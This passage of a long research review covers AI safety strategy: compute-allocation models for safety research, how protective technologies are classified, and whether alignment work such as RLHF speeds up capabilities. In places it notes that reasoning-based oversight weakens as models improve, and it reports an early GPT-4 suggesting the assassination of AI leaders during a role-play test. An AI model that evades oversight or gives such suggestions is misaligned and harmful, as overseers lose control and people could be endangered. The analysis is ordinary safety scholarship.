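The result depends on wealth leading to more spending on safety. Evidence for this includes the rising share of research that goes to health. Health is an imperfect comparison, though, because a patient who pays for treatment gets most of the benefit, while a company that prevents a global catastrophe gets very little of it. Aschenbrenner's mechanism also takes time, and an economy will not get much richer during an 18-month takeoff unless AI itself causes the growth.

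Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) apply the distinction between state risk and step risk to growth. They conclude that when remaining at the current level of technology is unsafe, faster development can lower total risk because society spends less time at each level. Their model treats technology as a single line along which society moves faster or slower. It therefore supports a claim about pace but cannot show whether moving researchers from capability to safety would reduce risk more.

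Jones returned to the subject in 2024 with a model of AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. How long society should run such an AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Society should accept much more risk if the AI also reduces mortality, and Bostrom favors less delay for the same reason.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, examines the case for faster science when science may help terrorists engineer viruses. He expects a "time of perils" in which such attacks are possible. Faster science starts this period earlier but also shortens it if defences speed up in proportion.

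Clancy points out that research funding often follows threats. After AIDS appeared, the main American funder of infectious-disease research grew much faster than its sister institutes, and about 5% of new scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. Biosecurity experts' forecasts also fit this pattern. He calculates that experts in a large forecasting tournament expected the annual chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity to peak at about 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.13%. Generalist forecasters with strong track records expected hardly any fall, from 0.06% to 0.05%. This kind of response comes largely after the first attack, so it helps only if humanity survives it.

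Another of Clancy's calculations suggests that general scientific progress may not favour defence enough. It assumes that only some larger change, such as transformative AI, ends the dangerous period. A programme that brings science forward by a year must then cut the annual extinction risk by about 2% to avoid increasing total risk. As a rough comparison, Clancy estimates that a year of science has typically cut ordinary mortality risk by about 0.26%. If those figures are right, faster science would have to be aimed at defence to offset the extra danger. He still favours faster science overall, because he trusts the generalists' much lower estimates of extinction risk.

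### Dividing a laboratory's compute

The closest match to differential technological development is a model in which a regulator can change the balance of research while leaving its overall pace alone. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds one for a single lab, using the same takeoff period as in the racing model. At full speed the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The danger each month is

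[h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S).

Here F is the model's capability, h is the danger of running a model at that level, k is the danger of each advance, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Half the learning comes without dedicated compute, for instance from watching models in use. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

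Suppose the regulator takes compute from customers and raises the safety share to 14.8%. Capability research continues as before, so every advance arrives on the same date, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If the lab does more of this safety work early in the takeoff, the chance falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. Early work reduces the risk more because three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed lab crosses in its last three months. The best plan Gan finds gives safety over a third of all compute at the start and returns it to 5% halfway up that scale.

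Taking the compute from capability research instead gives safety knowledge more time to build up but keeps the lab longer at each dangerous level. Because compute doubles every six months in the model, halving the research share postpones the end of the takeoff by only about four months. The delay also hurts customers, who get better models later. Which source the lab should use depends largely on whether it can give its research compute to customers once the takeoff ends. If it can, the compute for the first increases in safety should come from customers, and larger increases should also draw on research. If it can't, research should supply some of the compute from the start.

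Gan notes that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026. Taking a little compute from capability research causes less delay when research has a larger share of the budget. If most of the other compute goes to research, then in the model, taking compute from research causes less delay than taking it from customers. But that compute also serves free users and the company's own use of its models, so research's true share may be too low for that conclusion.

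Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the model to test whether a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a maximum delay of one year. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17. The lab has 30 months, but it must also build the model in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

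One plan that comes close to this limit first stops capability research for a year and puts all compute into safety. By then the lab has four times as much compute, so it can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8% if safety research is about 69% as productive as assumed. Customers get nothing until the takeoff is over, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The lab would also need a lead of at least a year over any rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to pauses agreed between countries, where growing compute leaves less and less time to respond to secret development.

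### Where the models agree and what nobody has measured

Gan's customer-funded plan most clearly supports the premise that the order of development matters. Under the plan, capabilities arrive exactly when they otherwise would, but the chance of catastrophe falls by about a third because more safety knowledge exists by then. Better safety research also lowers risk in the timing model once waiting is worthwhile, and in Gan's race, although competition there wastes up to a third of the gain. Safety research is less reliable as a complete solution, because firms can still race however fast safety improves.

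The models differ on whether slowing AI is good in itself. Slowing down helps when people use the time to learn how to make AI safe, and it hurts when it only prolongs exposure to danger. Gan's model includes both effects. When 14.8% of compute goes to safety, the harm outweighs the benefit if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as he assumes. In that case, cutting capability research makes catastrophe more likely unless the freed compute goes to something that reduces the risk. This threshold is specific to Gan's scenario, but anyone arguing for a slowdown needs some estimate of the equivalent threshold.

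Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. He derives his value from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that strict regulation would cut a 75% risk to about 40%. The 75% is also a judgement, and other estimates are lower. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the true figure is 25%, the front-loaded plan leaves a risk of 14%, and Gan's conclusions about who should pay don't change. His account of how fast the labs race is more sensitive to the figure. He chose how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning so that the labs would devote half their compute to capability research. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value for this advantage produces that share. The model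 then can't match the speed he assumed, but this doesn't mean that the labs would stop racing.

The safety tax is just as uncertain. Jensen and colleagues cite some benchmark evidence that safety improves with compute in a regular way, but there is far less research on this than on performance. Benchmarks also don't show whether what researchers learn from today's models will protect people from much stronger ones. Gan's main results rest on the assumption that it will. If safety knowledge loses its value as models change, the case for doing so much safety work at the start is weaker.

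## Telling risk-reducing technologies from risk-increasing ones

In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computers between capability research and safety research, on the assumption that everyone knows which is which. Real funders have to judge whether a project will lower risk, often years before anyone uses the result. The case for differential development depends on their being right reasonably often.

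Experts have made some bad mistakes in predicting the military effects of new technology. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

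### Three ways to lower a risk

Sandbrink and colleagues sort protective technologies by how they act on a risky one. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Examples include permissive action links, the coded locks the United States introduced on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and alignment training, which changes what an AI model tries to do. Sandberg warns that safety features often work badly when engineers add them late. Military resentment delayed the nuclear locks for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

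A defensive technology lowers the harm from a risky technology without changing it, as a vaccine does. For example, software that screens orders for synthetic DNA could stop someone from obtaining a virus that an AI model helped design, without changing the model. The same software is a safety technology when the risky technology is DNA synthesis, because it becomes part of the synthesis service. So whether a technology is defensive depends on which risky technology is being considered.

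A substitute technology gives the same benefit as a risky one with less risk. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which is poisonous, with CFCs, which are much safer in a kitchen. Nielsen counts this as a case of the market reducing risk without eliminating it. CFCs did reduce the risk of poisoning, but they turned out to damage the ozone layer, a threat nobody was looking for, and manufacturers had to replace them as well. In AI, a substitute might be a narrow model that only reads a hospital's scans, used instead of a general-purpose agent with access to all the hospital's computers.

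### Five disputed cases

Nielsen finds that well-informed people often say a technology's effect is obvious but disagree about what it is. His five examples are hard to classify for different reasons.

Second-strike nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. They could devastate another country, but their purpose is to deter it from attacking. Whether they lower risk depends on the owner's military doctrine, its relations with its rivals and how easily it could use the weapons for a surprise attack. Submarine missiles that can hit cities but not hardened missile silos are a fairly pure deterrent. More accurate missiles on the same submarine could also destroy a rival's weapons before the rival used them.

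Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make nuclear war more likely, even though such a shield looks purely defensive. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If its rival attacks first with all its warheads, 100 get through. If the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the rival can fire back only 100, and ten get through. The shield therefore protects its owner far better if the owner attacks first, and the rival knows this. Judging whether a shield reduces risk requires knowing how many warheads it would stop and how many would survive a first strike. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) suggests that the effect may also depend on whether the shield comes before or after many countries have long-range missiles.

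Vaccines are the easiest of the five to classify, and Nielsen thinks they clearly lower risk overall. A vaccine could raise risk if an army vaccinated its own soldiers and then spread the disease. The effect depends on who can get the vaccine and how quickly everyone else could make it.

Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with superintelligent AI. They might also let a company or government influence what people think. Nielsen would ask who owns the devices, how secure they are, whether open-source versions exist and whether a single failure could affect everyone. Developers have not yet settled most of these questions, so nobody can classify the technology as a whole as risk-reducing or risk-increasing, but a funder can still pay for the safer designs.

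Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, might limit global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon, and with it the food supply of a large population. Nielsen cites Bostrom as someone who thinks geoengineering is obviously dangerous, but in 2019 Bostrom warned only against forms that would let random individuals drastically change the climate on their own. To judge whether geoengineering reduces risk, one would therefore need to know how many people could do it and how it would affect rainfall in each region.

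The number of people who can take a harmful step matters because of what Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. Even if they all mean well, one mistaken judgement is enough for the step to happen. If five independent actors each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. With 50 actors, it is about 92%.

Sandberg points out that the same logic helps protective projects, because one willing funder is enough even if all the others wrongly say no. This is an advantage only if the project is in fact protective. If many funders each have a small chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one, at least one of them will probably fund it.

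### How Bostrom's 2002 judgements have aged

Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance as well as superintelligence. He recommended pursuing surveillance vigorously and thought it would make rules against dangerous technologies easier to enforce. In a footnote, he conceded that dictators could use it and recommended two-way transparency, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them. Nielsen expects surveillance to raise risk by default and regards a provably beneficial version as speculative. Both think the outcome depends on safeguards, though Bostrom mentioned them only in the footnote. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still treats how to design surveillance with little risk of abuse as an open research question.

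Bostrom's view of the benefits of superintelligence has hardly changed. In 2026 he still expected an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. But the nanotechnology at the centre of his 2002 argument has not arrived. In that argument, he expected superintelligence to shorten the period between the arrival of dangerous nanobots and a defence against them. Nielsen questions this step, because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

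A judgement about whether a technology reduces or increases risk can become outdated even if it was made carefully. Bostrom gave his reasons, so later readers can check which of them still hold, but this has not brought agreement. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom replied to critics that the paper explores one ethical standpoint and does not represent his overall view.

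### When foresight works

Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects. Sandberg thinks predicting these effects is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly or in a controlled way. AI partly meets each of these conditions.

Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Similarly, the danger of superintelligence follows from its definition. A system that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work would give great power to whoever controls it, or hold that power itself if nobody does. Nielsen argues that this power is the root of the problem, since even a perfectly obedient system could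 do enormous harm if a doomsday cult controlled it. It is much harder to infer the danger of a single research advance from its definition. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, first appeared in 2017 as a better method of machine translation.

Small steps help because people can study a weak version of a danger before the strong one arrives. Sandberg thought it very foreseeable that large language models would enable new kinds of scams and disinformation, since they scaled up what earlier language software could already do. This works less well when an ability has no visible weak version, or when the steps come as fast as they do late in Gan's full-speed scenario.

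Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to study crashes and add seat belts and airbags. Software can spread around the world in a day, and Nielsen notes that a few years after a frontier AI system appears, a tiny team with little money can often outperform it. But developers have some control over how AI spreads. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot get them back. How a developer releases a model therefore affects how much anyone can learn about its risks in time to act on them.

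### General-purpose technologies

Sandberg considers general-purpose technologies the hardest to judge, because their effects are unpredictable and usually mixed. The same frontier model, for example, can tutor a child, write malware and check a vaccine design. The mathematician John von Neumann thought the problem applied to technology in general. He wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He expected that dealing with the problem would take a long series of small, correct decisions rather than a general solution.

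People who can't agree whether a general-purpose technology is good or bad may still agree about a particular safeguard. Sandberg borrows three tests for when a technical fix is likely to work: it acts directly on the cause of the problem, people agree on how to measure its success, and it improves an existing technique. Encryption that resists quantum computers passes all three. It would replace current encryption, nearly all of which future quantum computers will be able to break. Cryptographers broadly agree on what a secure replacement has to do, and they have decades of work to build on.

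Alignment does less well. It acts directly on the cause, and researchers have existing training methods to improve. But people disagree about whose values a system should follow, and there is no agreed test of whether a system much more capable than its testers is safe. One can be confident that successful alignment would lower the risk of losing control of AI, but much less confident that a given project is bringing alignment closer.

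Defending against a general-purpose technology is also difficult because an attacker can choose the weakest point. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology while governing AI only lightly, because that approach would require an effective defence against every weapon of mass destruction. Partial defences can still remove some of the risks, so a good defence against engineered viruses, for example, is worth having even if it does not protect the power grid.

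### When the danger has to come first

One objection to the principle is that people sometimes can't develop a defense against a danger until the danger exists. Vaccine developers need a virus to study, or at least its genetic sequence. AI companies often say they have to build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen thinks they are right about aligning their own systems, but also thinks the work is likely to lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

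A protective technology can sometimes be developed before the technology it protects against. Cryptographers can work on quantum-safe encryption now because they already know from theory what a powerful quantum computer could do. Nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI, so the objection that protective work has to wait is stronger for AI.

Even so, this argument supports less than people sometimes think. Vaccine developers need a sample in a secure laboratory, but they don't need an epidemic. Suppose an AI laboratory builds a dangerous system and needs three years of work on it to develop a safeguard, but outsiders can copy the design in two. The world is then exposed for one year. If the laboratory builds the system sooner, every date moves forward and the exposure still lasts a year. If it keeps the design secret for another year, the safeguard is ready before outsiders can copy the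 system.

An earlier start would help if outsiders were going to build the system on a fixed date anyway, because the laboratory would have longer to work on the safeguard. The disagreement is partly about how much a leader's progress, including its safety research, speeds up its followers, and partly about how much researchers can learn from weaker models. If those models are good enough for the next few years of alignment work, that work doesn't justify building a stronger one.

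### Who holds the protection

Protective technology also gives power to whoever has it. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes defensive technologies as ones that preserve the status quo by preventing changes to it, detecting them or reversing them quickly. That is desirable when it keeps a building from catching fire, but less so under a dictatorship. The essay's AI example is research that makes models harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their rules. This protects the public from people who want a chatbot's help with a crime, but it would also help a dictator who uses models to monitor the internet, because dissidents could no longer evade those models by tricking them.

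A country with better bunkers may also be more willing to start a war, and its enemies may attack before the bunkers are finished. The essay considers bunkers that would destroy themselves if their owner started a war illegitimately, but concedes that organisations are very unlikely to accept technology designed to fail in this way.

The essay still argues that most defensive technologies will probably do more good than harm, because people agree about much of what they want to protect. Protection against fires and natural pandemics is the safest choice, because there is no human opponent whose cause might be just. Where there is an opponent, a developer might still release a defence if it would protect many people and those who stole it could harm only a few, or if it would keep malicious people from getting more powerful technology. Wide access often weakens the objection. A vaccine might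 give an army an advantage if no one else had it, but not much of one if every country could make it. Wide access would not help the dissidents, however, since the dictator would also have the robust models.

### What a usable judgement needs

Nielsen admits that these difficulties make it tempting to give up on long-range foresight and respond to problems as they come up. That has worked well where failures are visible and survivable. After several early Comet jets crashed, for example, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Responding to problems as they come up works badly for harms that are slow, widely shared or hard to measure, and it can't work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it.

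A more practical response is to make judgements narrow enough to test. One example is that, over the next three years, improved screening of DNA orders will make it harder for a small group without its own synthesis machine to obtain a dangerous virus, even with an AI model's help. Unlike "DNA screening lowers risk", this specifies a threat, an actor and a period. It would clearly be overturned if such groups could afford benchtop synthesis machines, because they would no longer need to order DNA from anyone.

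The judgement should also have a review date. Nielsen wants independent people from different backgrounds to re-evaluate it regularly, and suggests prediction markets might help. For DNA screening, a funder could ask outside reviewers to reassess the judgement every year, and immediately if a benchtop machine becomes affordable for a small group.

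## Whether alignment and interpretability research also speeds up capabilities

Alignment is the work people most often want to advance first, usually along with interpretability. But a model that does what its users intend is a better product, and a researcher who learns why a model works may see how to build a stronger one. Spillover is the advance in dangerous capability that safety work causes as a side effect, which the textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* calls "capabilities externalities".

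### How safety work can bring danger nearer

Much of the spillover is financial. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that a more helpful chatbot earns its developer more money to spend on training the next model. Rivals may respond by investing too. More useful models also help engineers build their successors. They could help safety researchers as well, though *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

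Some money meant for safety may fund capabilities research instead. Guest and his co-authors expect capability researchers to describe their projects as alignment when they apply for grants, especially to large programmes with vague definitions. Talking about the dangers of AI can also speed up capabilities, because an argument that AI could be catastrophic usually implies that it could be very powerful. Concern about large-scale risks was part of the reason people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

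Safety work can also reassure developers enough that they deploy a system too soon. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 units of harm to society, of which the developer would bear 100. Deployment would earn the developer 8 units and benefit society by 20 in total. The developer will deploy once the chance of an accident falls below 8%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. An alignment technique that cuts the chance from 10% to 5% therefore makes society worse off, because the developer will deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Further alignment work could bring the chance below 2%, and a regulator could block deployment until then.

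### Measuring the change in the gap

A project that makes AI safer in absolute terms can still leave the world less protected if it speeds up a dangerous capability more than it speeds up protection against that capability. If the project brings the protection forward by *s* months and the danger forward by *c* months, the gap between the danger's arrival and the protection's arrival shrinks by *s* − *c* months.

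Suppose a dangerous capability is due in month 24 and the safeguard against it in month 36. A new method brings the safeguard forward by six months and the capability by two, so the gap between them shrinks from twelve months to eight. But all other protective work now has two months less before the capability arrives. If a safeguard against a different misuse of the same capability is due in month 30, its gap grows from six months to eight.

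The total is still two months better. If every unprotected month is equally dangerous, two such delayed safeguards would cancel the gain, and three would make the method harmful on net. A safeguard that would have been ready well before the danger loses only some spare time. A funder therefore needs to know how much other protective work is unfinished, as well as what the project will achieve. Faster progress can also weaken protections people already rely on. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that oversight through visible reasoning is becoming less effective as models improve.

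Guest and colleagues describe the aim as a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. The ratio can mislead when applied to one project in isolation. A project that brings protection forward by two months and danger forward by half a month has a better ratio than the one above, but it closes the gap by only a month and a half instead of four. The ratio becomes a better guide when many safeguards are late, because the spillover into capabilities then widens the gap for each of them.

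### Training from human feedback

The longest argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was for people to evaluate a system's actions and train it on their evaluations. He expected the basic version to run into problems, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and a system might behave well only until it no longer had to. But proposed remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients. He thought researchers would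 struggle to test these remedies until the basic version worked.

OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT. One critic, replying to Christiano, called RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy for the public to use and few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought training ChatGPT to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

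The evidence they had was poor. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, though the two models may have differed in other ways, such as their underlying data. The critic later cited "Sydney", the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an example of a chatbot made without RLHF, and considered it commercially unviable. But the critic was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

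The two sides' estimates of the effect were closer than they first sounded. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. The reply estimated that this would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all intellectual work, by one or two weeks. It put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, which would raise the estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten. The critic also saw a small chance that the race between companies would make the effect much larger. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought AGI forward by a few days.

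If RLHF sped up capabilities by a few weeks, it could easily have been worthwhile, but only if it brings protection forward by more than that. How much it brings protection forward is much harder to estimate, because that depends on whether methods built on RLHF will work on systems far more capable than the people judging them. Christiano doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment. He wants researchers to show that a project addresses an important failure.

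Christiano also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. One commenter objected that in that case his work did no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. That is true, but it also applies to the spillover into capabilities. If he brought RLHF forward by a year, he is responsible for both safety research and products arriving a year earlier. His argument reduces both the benefit and the harm attributable to his work, without showing which is larger.

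A stronger defence is that usable models help safety researchers. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen on systems close to posing a real risk, because such systems can show the relevant failures. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate what models could do, and that there would be a more abrupt jump when they found out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) answers the wider claim that alignment research needs stronger models by pointing out that restraint gives safety researchers more time. That reply is weaker against RLHF, which directly makes an existing model easier to work with.

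### What safety benchmarks measure

A funder who wants to apply the gap test needs a way to measure safety separately from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks do this. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability, where 100% means the same order and zero means no relation.

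Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%. The amount of training compute predicted the two alignment rankings about as well as the capability score did. About half the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied tracked general capability. A company can therefore raise its score on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

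These correlations don't measure spillover. Bigger models may do better on a safety test even if no safety researcher worked on them, and a benchmark uncorrelated with capability may measure something useless. To find a technique's direct spillover, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without the technique and compare both safety and capability. This comparison would still miss the technique's effect on investment.

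Still, the study undermines a common way of choosing projects, because Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. They also found plausible arguments for and against treating alignment as a separate goal. They cite methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable, so some safety gains can be separated from capability gains. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since then. But researchers still commonly rely on such scores. Silva (2026) found in *Whose Safety?* that 94% of the safety papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 used automated metrics.

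### Interpretability and selective publication

Interpretability research might let people detect a model that is deceiving them, but it can also show engineers which parts of a design make a model perform well. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on letting models handle longer texts, in which Michael Poli and co-workers said the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. This is good evidence that interpretability research can contribute to capabilities, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how much later researchers would have found the same design another way.

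Guest and colleagues would be surprised if such insights were a major effect of alignment work, since so many people are already looking for capability improvements directly. They also mention that interpretability could help companies deploy models sooner by helping them meet legal requirements to explain automated decisions. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent also worried about studies that forecast which abilities will emerge in future models, because the advances these studies enable could offset their safety benefit.

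Researchers can limit this kind of spillover by choosing who sees their findings. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who build safeguards, perhaps through a national AI safety institute. They concede that secrecy makes it harder for others to check and extend the work, and they think it will often be the wrong choice. Secrecy also doesn't prevent spillover through products, since ChatGPT would still have attracted investors if OpenAI had kept every detail of RLHF secret.

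Public funders can take a simpler precaution, which is to avoid paying for research that companies will fund anyway. OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and an outside tester found that this version would suggest assassinating AI leaders when he played an anti-AI radical. OpenAI then used another round of RLHF to make the model less harmful. Companies have strong reasons to pay for helpfulness, so Guest and colleagues would direct public money towards work that mainly lowers large-scale risks. Their examples include detecting unusual behaviour and creating small misaligned models to study in the laboratory. Because some of their reviewers disagreed with the examples, Guest and colleagues also recommend consulting outside experts and formally trying to find fault with each proposal.

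### How much AI research is safety research

Christiano expected spillover to be a small part of capability progress partly because few people worked on safety, but that has changed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper at three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. The share about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and interpretability was the largest category of safety research. Silva used a similar method on 69,290 papers from a wider set of conferences and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

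Suppose each safety researcher contributes a quarter as much to capabilities as any other researcher in the field. If safety researchers made up 1% of the field, they would supply about 0.25% of capability progress, or roughly one day's worth a year. At 8.3%, they would supply about 2.2%, or eight days' worth. The protective work grows too, so the spillover is no larger relative to the protection each researcher provides, but the total is harder to dismiss as negligible.

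The share of AI papers that count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. Silva's definition covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, and leaves discrimination and privacy to a separate ethics category. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a broader category, "safety and reliability", and covers only papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. That category made up 20% of corporate papers (255 of 1,272) and 14% of academic ones (438 of 3,140).

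Papers also contain little information about how companies divide their resources. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories report how they allocate compute. The company estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan notes that this estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic cautioned that the figure may understate the effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

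Outsiders have reason to want a firmer commitment. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reporting that it never did so. Gan tests rules that fix a safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. In his model, committing early has little downside unless safety work also advances capability. That spillover changes the downside of each rule and which rules a regulator can feasibly adopt. Such a rule would also need to define safety work strictly enough that a company couldn't comply by making its chatbot more helpful.

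## Whether the order of technologies can be changed

The third premise is that funders, companies and governments can change the order in which technologies arrive. Reserving compute for safety research, for example, is useful only if it changes what arrives first. People who doubt this premise often confuse three claims. One is that technology develops by its own logic, so each invention appears soon after the inventions it depends on. Another is that competition forces adoption, because a firm or army that refuses a useful technology loses to one that accepts it. The last is Bostrom's completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important capability, which could be true whatever order the capabilities arrive in.

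Technologies have to come in a certain order only when one depends on another. Nobody could have built a telescope before learning to grind lenses, but rockets and nuclear weapons don't depend on each other this way. Sandberg imagines a history in which space rocketry came first, and humanity might have had settlements away from Earth before it had nuclear weapons.

Competition affects the order in which technologies arrive. It is strongest when rivals are closely matched and a technology offers a large, quick advantage, and it favours technologies that benefit whoever buys them. An army will pay for better missiles, but hardly anyone will pay for a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Without deliberate effort, competition may therefore produce dangerous technologies before the ones that protect against them.

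### Simultaneous invention

The usual evidence that technological development has an internal logic is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives several examples. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of them invented by independent teams at nearly the same time.

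Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of examples show only that simultaneous discovery is possible. He looked for studies that cover a whole population of ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein model in one database before publishing, and 2.9% of those proteins involved independent discovery. Only about 0.02% of patents were subject to disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance of rediscovery each year, it is more likely than not that no one will rediscover it in the next twenty years.

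Important ideas attract more people to work on them. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historic. Potter found some parallel effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. The 105 include inventions with designs that nobody could yet build, such as a transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs made a working one. Potter also had to judge who had copied whom. For example, Thomas Hancock began work on vulcanising rubber only after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

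Potter's list contains only successful, important inventions, which probably explains most of the difference from Clancy's figures. Clancy suspects that losing any one inventor would change the details of technology but not its main lines. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody finds it within twenty years is only 12%.

When many teams are chasing the same advance in AI capability, one team dropping out hardly changes when it arrives. But if almost nobody is working on a safeguard, funding the work now could bring it forward by a long way. With a steady 3% chance of discovery a year, for example, the average wait is 33 years. Clancy thinks the ideas most easily missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter doubts that people miss many such ideas, because his list includes some and the rate of parallel invention is still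 high, but he calls this weak evidence.

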